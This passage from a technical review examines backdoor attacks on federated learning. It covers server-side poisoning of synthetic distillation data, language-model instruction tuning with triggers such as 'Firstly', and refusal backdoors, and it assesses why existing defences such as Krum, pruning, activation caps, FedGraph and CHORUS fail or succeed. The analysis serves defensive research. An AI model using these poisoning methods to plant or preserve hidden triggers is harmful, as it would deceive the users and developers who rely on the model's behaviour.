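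The news results also count against the idea that distillation reinforces the backdoor. Both studies used 10 clients, DistilBERT and an inserted sentence as the trigger. When only the starting model was poisoned and there was no distillation, the attack success rate was 95.57% on IID data and 98.98% on non-IID data. When both the starting model and the distillation data were poisoned, it was 76.07% and 71.00%. If distillation strengthened the backdoor on text, as it seems to on images, the rates with distillation should be at least as high as those without it.

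Distillation may have weakened the backdoor on text. If clean training leads the clients to make less confident predictions on triggered news items, distillation trains the server's model to reproduce that lower confidence, whereas with plain averaging the server doesn't change the weights after averaging them. But the two studies may also have differed in how long the clients trained and how they divided the data. Running the three-way comparison on news items, along with a version that has a poisoned start and no distillation, would show whether reusing the data helps or hinders the attacker on text.

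## Why federated defences miss these backdoors, and one that bounds activations

Most federated defences guard against dishonest clients by examining what clients send to the server. When a backdoor comes from the server's own synthetic data, every client is honest. In the 2025 version of their study of server-side distillation, Li and colleagues tested seven existing defences against such an attack.

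### Seven defences and the assumption behind most of them

Six of the defences act while the server combines the clients' updates:

- Norm limits scale down any update above a fixed size, so that no client can move the model far in one round.
- Differential privacy limits the size of updates in the same way and then adds random noise to the combined model, to drown out what remains of a malicious update.
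- Krum keeps only the single update that lies closest to the others.
- ClipCluster limits the size of updates, groups them by direction and averages the largest group.
- SignGuard counts the positive and negative values in each update and rejects clients with an unusual mix.
- RFOUT filters out outlying values before averaging.

Pruning starts only after training ends. Clients run the model on their private data to measure how strongly each neuron responds. The server then removes the least active neurons, because a neuron that clean data hardly activates may exist only to detect a trigger. Li and colleagues removed 20%.

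Apart from pruning, these methods assume that malicious updates come from a minority of clients and look unusual. Suppose, for illustration, that a backdoor works once a certain weight reaches 5. If one of ten clients attacks a clean model, it has to return a change of about +50, because averaging divides the change by ten. The honest clients return changes between −0.3 and 0.3, so the attacker stands out. But if the server has trained its starting model on poisoned data, the weight is already 5 before the first round. All ten clients then return small changes such as −0.1 or −0.3, and the average leaves the weight at about 4.8. After the defence has run, the server's distillation on poisoned data pushes the weight back up.

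### How the seven performed

Li and colleagues tested each defence on images in 16 settings, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, few or many clients, IID or non-IID data, and identical or different architectures. The table shows averages of their results.

| Defence | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR | Average accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 81.6%, 96.5% | – |
| Norm limits | 74.7% | 45.5%, 95.6% | 4.1 |
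| Norm limits and noise | 75.0% | 43.7%, 96.3% | 9.8 |
| Krum | 88.7% | 79.2%, 96.4% | 10.4 |
| ClipCluster | 90.7% | 80.0%, 96.4% | 2.3 |
| SignGuard | 90.9% | 81.1%, 96.5% | 0.3 |
| RFOUT | 89.5% | 64.8%, 96.4% | 0.5 |
| Pruning | 74.4% | 62.2%, 87.2% | 1.1 |

ClipCluster, SignGuard and RFOUT made almost no difference, as expected, because they search for unusual clients and there were none. Krum did little better and sometimes reduced accuracy severely. With 10 clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, it lowered accuracy by 44 points, probably because it keeps only one client's model and each client's data came mostly from a few classes.

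Norm limits and noise lowered the ASR to between 44% and 59% on non-IID CIFAR-100 data. The clients sent no malicious updates, so the defences cannot have worked by shrinking them, and Li and colleagues do not explain the drop. Noise also reduced accuracy by more than 10 points in seven of the 16 settings, although Li and colleagues had meant to keep the loss within 10%.

Li and colleagues call pruning the most effective of the seven defences because it comes after the last round of distillation, so nothing can restore what it removes. Its average ASR was the lowest, but only by a fraction of a point. Its main advantage was that it reduced accuracy only about a quarter as much as norm limits did. Pruning had the lowest ASR in seven settings, all on CIFAR-10, while norm limits or noise had a lower ASR in all eight CIFAR-100 settings. The published pruning results for 10 and 100 clients on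 IID CIFAR-10 data with identical architectures agree to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

On news items, the attack success rate was still 37.8% to 71.2% after pruning. With noise it was 38.8% to 50.8%, but the noise also lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points.

Pruning works only if the backdoor has its own neurons, as it did in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network. In the federated attack, the server's model learned the task and the backdoor together over 150 passes through the synthetic data, so the two may share many neurons. That would explain why so much of the backdoor survived pruning, but Li and colleagues did not look inside the models to check.

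### A cap on each activation

Bi and Li (October 2024, revised 2025) examine the model instead of the clients. They build on earlier findings that a triggered input produces abnormally large activations in a backdoored model's hidden layers. If this happens regardless of how the backdoor got in, capping activations should weaken both server-side and client-side attacks.

The method replaces each activation v in a chosen layer with min(v, z), where z is that activation's cap. Bi and Li put caps at the end of each of ResNet-18's four main stages. After every round, the server adjusts the caps to minimise

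$$H(Z,\lambda)=\sum_{x\in D_{\text{syn}},\,c}\big[\bar G_c(x;Z)-G_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_{l\in K}\lVert z_l\rVert_2$$

G_c(x) is the model's score for class c on the synthetic example x, and Ḡ_c(x; Z) is the same score with the caps Z in place. K is the set of chosen layers, z_l is the list of caps in layer l, and λ is a weight. The squared differences keep the model's outputs close to their original values, while the penalty on z pushes the caps down. The model's own weights stay fixed.

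In an invented example, a model has two activations, a and b. Its score for "dog" is 2a, and its score for "airplane", the attacker's label, is b.

| Picture | a and b | No cap | b capped at 5 | b capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 and 1 | 6 to 1, dog | 6 to 1, dog | 6 to 1, dog |
| Airplane | 1.5 and 4 | 3 to 4, airplane | 3 to 4, airplane | 3 to 2, dog |
| Dog with the trigger | 3 and 12 | 6 to 12, airplane | 6 to 5, dog | 6 to 2, dog |

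A cap of 5 disables the trigger without affecting clean pictures. A cap of 2 also disables it, but the model then misclassifies real airplanes.

If the synthetic data is poisoned, the formula also favours higher caps, which weaken the defence. Bi and Li compare scores rather than labels because some labels may be false. But a backdoored model's scores for a triggered dog are wrong too, and the formula rewards the capped model for reproducing them. In the example, lowering the cap from 12 to 5 adds 7², or 49, to the formula's total for every triggered dog in the data, and takes only 7λ off the penalty.

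The rule for setting λ has a similar problem. Bi and Li start λ at 1 and multiply it by 1.1 after each round in which the caps lower accuracy on the synthetic data by less than 10 points. Otherwise, they divide it by 1.1. If the server measures accuracy against the dataset's own labels, caps that removed the backdoor completely would appear to lower it by about 18 points on CIFAR-10, because 18% of the labels are false. The rule would then reduce λ, which loosens the caps. Bi and Li do not discuss this conflict, but the defence still worked in the experiments, perhaps because the server takes only five optimisation steps per round and never reaches the exact minimum.

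The server does not send clients the caps until training ends, so that a dishonest client cannot adjust its updates to them. Training therefore proceeds as it would without a defence, and the weights still contain the backdoor. The caps suppress it only while they are in place, so anyone who took the weights without them would have a backdoored model.

### How much the caps suppressed

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 10 clients and identical architectures. In the client-side attacks, two of the clients were malicious. The Blend and SIG triggers faintly cover the whole picture, whereas the *BadNets* trigger is a small patch.

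| Where the poison entered | Trigger | Client data | ASR without caps | ASR with caps | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Patch | IID | 92.67% | 4.68% | 3.14 |
| Synthetic data | Patch | Non-IID | 90.43% | 19.15% | 0.16 |
| Two clients | Patch | IID | 96.50% | 29.25% | 3.50 |
| Two clients | Patch | Non-IID | 60.38% | 30.08% | 0.69 |
| Two clients | Blend | IID | 90.04% | 41.27% | 6.80 |
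| Two clients | Blend | Non-IID | 92.36% | 37.36% | 1.43 |
| Two clients | SIG | IID | 85.42% | 22.43% | 6.36 |
| Two clients | SIG | Non-IID | 73.52% | 36.34% | 2.14 |

Against poisoned synthetic data, the caps did far better than any of the seven older defences. Over the same 16 kinds of setting, they reduced the average ASR to 12.0% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The worst result was an ASR of 23.13%, for non-IID CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and different architectures. Some of the remaining ASR was probably ordinary error. Li and colleagues' rate without an attack was 11.25% for non-IID CIFAR-10 with 10 clients, so the backdoor may account for only about 8 points of a remaining ASR of 19.15%.

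The caps can remove a sizeable share of a model's accuracy. With 100 clients and IID data, they lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 2.66 points from 20.3%, a loss of about an eighth. On CIFAR-10 without any attack, they lowered accuracy by at most 1.48 points.

The caps were much weaker against malicious clients, even when the trigger was the same patch. The trigger still worked on 22% to 41% of inputs, which would be useful to most attackers, although Bi and Li describe their method as a unified defence. They do not explain why the results differ between the two routes.

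All these results come from small images and one architecture, ResNet-18 with a few added layers. Bi and Li tested server-side poisoning with only one kind of trigger, and did not test text triggers or an attacker who knows about the caps. The caps may do little against any triggers that work without unusually large activations.

The comparison with the older defences also provides no independent confirmation. Xi Li co-wrote both papers, and they report identical image results for all seven defences despite describing different experiments. For CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report 5 clients in the small federation and 20 in the large one, whereas Bi and Li report 10 and 100. If the results come from the same runs, at least one of the descriptions is wrong.

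### Honest clients with poisoned data

Honest clients can also introduce poisoned data. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied clients that jointly fine-tune a language model on instructions, some of which come from public collections where an attacker has planted examples. Ten clients trained LoRA adapters for Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B on question-answering data. With 10% of the data poisoned, the ASR was between 92.8% and 99.5%, whether the trigger was a rare string or the ordinary word "Firstly". With 2% poisoned and spread evenly, the ASR exceeded 70%.

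Outlier checks worked or failed depending on how many clients held poisoned data. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, kept the ASR close to zero while those clients were a minority, but both failed when they became the majority. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before robustly combining them all, also failed at that point and had let the ASR rise even earlier. Two of the three defences therefore worked when most clients were clean, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against scattered poison. Their experiment does support the explanation for why defences fail against poisoned synthetic data, where no client is free of the backdoor.

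They also measured when a backdoor is visible in the combined update Δ. If P is the projection onto the direction in which poisoned examples push the weights, their signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{BSNR}=\frac{\lVert P\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta-P\Delta\rVert^2}$$

For an update of (3, 4) and a backdoor direction along the first axis, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. During training, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined. Once a model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples cause little error and therefore little change, so clients that hold them send updates much like everyone else's. A model that learns its backdoor on the server goes through the phase in which poisoned updates stand out before any client has sent one. The ratio is useful for research but cannot be used to detect attacks in practice, because estimating the backdoor direction requires knowing which clients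 have poisoned data.

### Newer defences for shared language models

Several defences from 2026 address language models, though they too concentrate on dishonest participants. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) noticed that malicious clients in federated fine-tuning can resemble one another more than honest clients do, because they share a goal. Their server links two clients when the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network and ignores clients outside the main cluster. In tests with up to four malicious clients out of ten, where the backdoor made a Llama model write negative text, FedGraph caught 95.5% of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded 2.33% of the honest ones. FreqFed caught 23% of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded 52% of the honest ones.

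*FedGraph* claims in its summary that attack success rates are consistently below 10%, but its results include 21% for one attack meant to make Llama comply with harmful requests and 18% for one meant to make it refuse harmless ones. On sentiment classification, the rates were 29% to 50%, though they were about as high without the trigger, so they mostly reflect ordinary mistakes. The models' general quality is a greater concern, with a perplexity of 353 under FedGraph and more than 255,000 under plain averaging. Results from models this poor make it hard to judge how well the defence would protect a useful one.

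Another way to detect a backdoor is to test how a model behaves. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, do this in a network without a server, where participants exchange adapters with their neighbours. The backdoor makes a model refuse any request that contains the trigger. Their method, CHORUS, applies two tests to each adapter a participant receives:

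1. The participant shows the adapter an example in which an arbitrary word leads to a refusal, then makes a request that contains the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one. Everyone who received the adapter shares their scores and votes.
2. The participants collect phrases the adapter may have memorised, and measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it. A memorised phrase is already likely, so its probability hardly changes.

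In the second test, each participant compares a neighbour's adapter with their own. If a refusal phrase raises the average log-probability per token by 2.0 in the participant's adapter and by 0.1 in the neighbour's, the ratio is 0.05, which points to memorisation. A ratio near 1 would be normal.

With one attacker among 16 participants, CHORUS rejected every backdoored adapter and at most 4.7% of the honest ones. The average ASR among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, about the level of ordinary refusals. Training took three to four times as long. The method covers only refusal backdoors and requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest.

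CHORUS does not depend on updates looking unusual, so it is a more promising starting point for inherited backdoors. But its second test needs a clean adapter for comparison. If everyone had started from the same backdoored model, both adapters would handle the phrase similarly and the ratio would be close to 1. The first test uses a fixed threshold, so it might still raise an alarm, but it would do so for every participant at once. Biswas and colleagues did not test this case.

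### When clients train only the last layers

In federated transfer learning, the server trains a feature extractor on public data and freezes it, and the clients train only the classification layers. This limits what a dishonest client can change, but in *Let's focus*, Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) found that it does not make older defences reliable. They tested Trimmed Mean, Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME and CrowdGuard against an attack by malicious clients. On most of their image datasets, the attack worked about as well as it did without them. On traffic signs, four of the five defences lowered the attack's success rate, but it could still exceed 50%.

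FoolsGold made matters worse on every dataset. Like FedGraph, it treats very similar clients as colluding. Here the honest clients' updates converged, so FoolsGold reduced their influence and gave the attackers full weight. Whether a similarity rule works therefore depends on how varied the honest clients' data and updates are.

Softening the server model's training labels before the federation starts was a somewhat more useful defence. With three classes and a setting of 0.2, the correct class gets a label of 0.8 and two similar classes get 0.1 each. On photographs of house numbers, raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the attack success rate from 61% to 32%, while accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93%. The trade-off was less favourable on other datasets. Arazzi and colleagues point out that none of these defences was designed for transfer learning. They also assume an honest server. If the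 frozen extractor contained a backdoor, every client would inherit it and none could remove it by training.

### Inspecting the data, and what inspection cannot see

Counting the labels in the synthetic data would have exposed the poisoned images, without anyone having to know the trigger or look at the pictures. The server asks for 100 pictures in each of CIFAR-100's classes. The attacker then moves 20% of the pictures in 99 classes to the target class, which should leave 2,080 pictures in that class and 80 in each of the others. On CIFAR-10, the target class would have 2,800 pictures and the others 800 each. Even at a poisoning rate of 10%, around which the attack became effective, it would be about twice as large as each of the others.

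Text for tuning a language model has no classes to count. Zhao and colleagues studied a setting where only the clients could inspect this text, and they recommend more research on how clients can clean their data.

Some influences of the generating model may be invisible to any inspection. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the trait. A second model fine-tuned on the numbers also became fond of owls. The trait transferred when the two models shared a base model, but generally did not when their base models differed.

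A short calculation shows why a common origin matters. Suppose that both models start from the weights θ₀ and that the trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. The teacher's outputs on some set of inputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how each weight affects those outputs. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student by

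$$\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta\theta\cdot\delta\approx\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student moves towards the teacher, or at least never away from it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the student and teacher have different starting points, the same weights serve different functions in each and the argument no longer holds.

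A backdoor should be harder to pass on than a general trait. If δ includes a part δ_b that affects only triggered inputs, Jδ_b is close to zero on data without the trigger, so the step has almost no component along δ_b. This agrees with the federated experiments and with De Muri and colleagues' results, in which backdoors mostly faded or failed to pass on when the distillation data lacked the trigger.

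The generators in the federated attacks shared no base model with the small models trained on their output, so the backdoors are unlikely to have passed through subliminal learning. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a language model to write training data for another. Data that passes every inspection can then still transmit the first version's general tendencies, so the developer also needs to know which model wrote the data and whether that model is sound.
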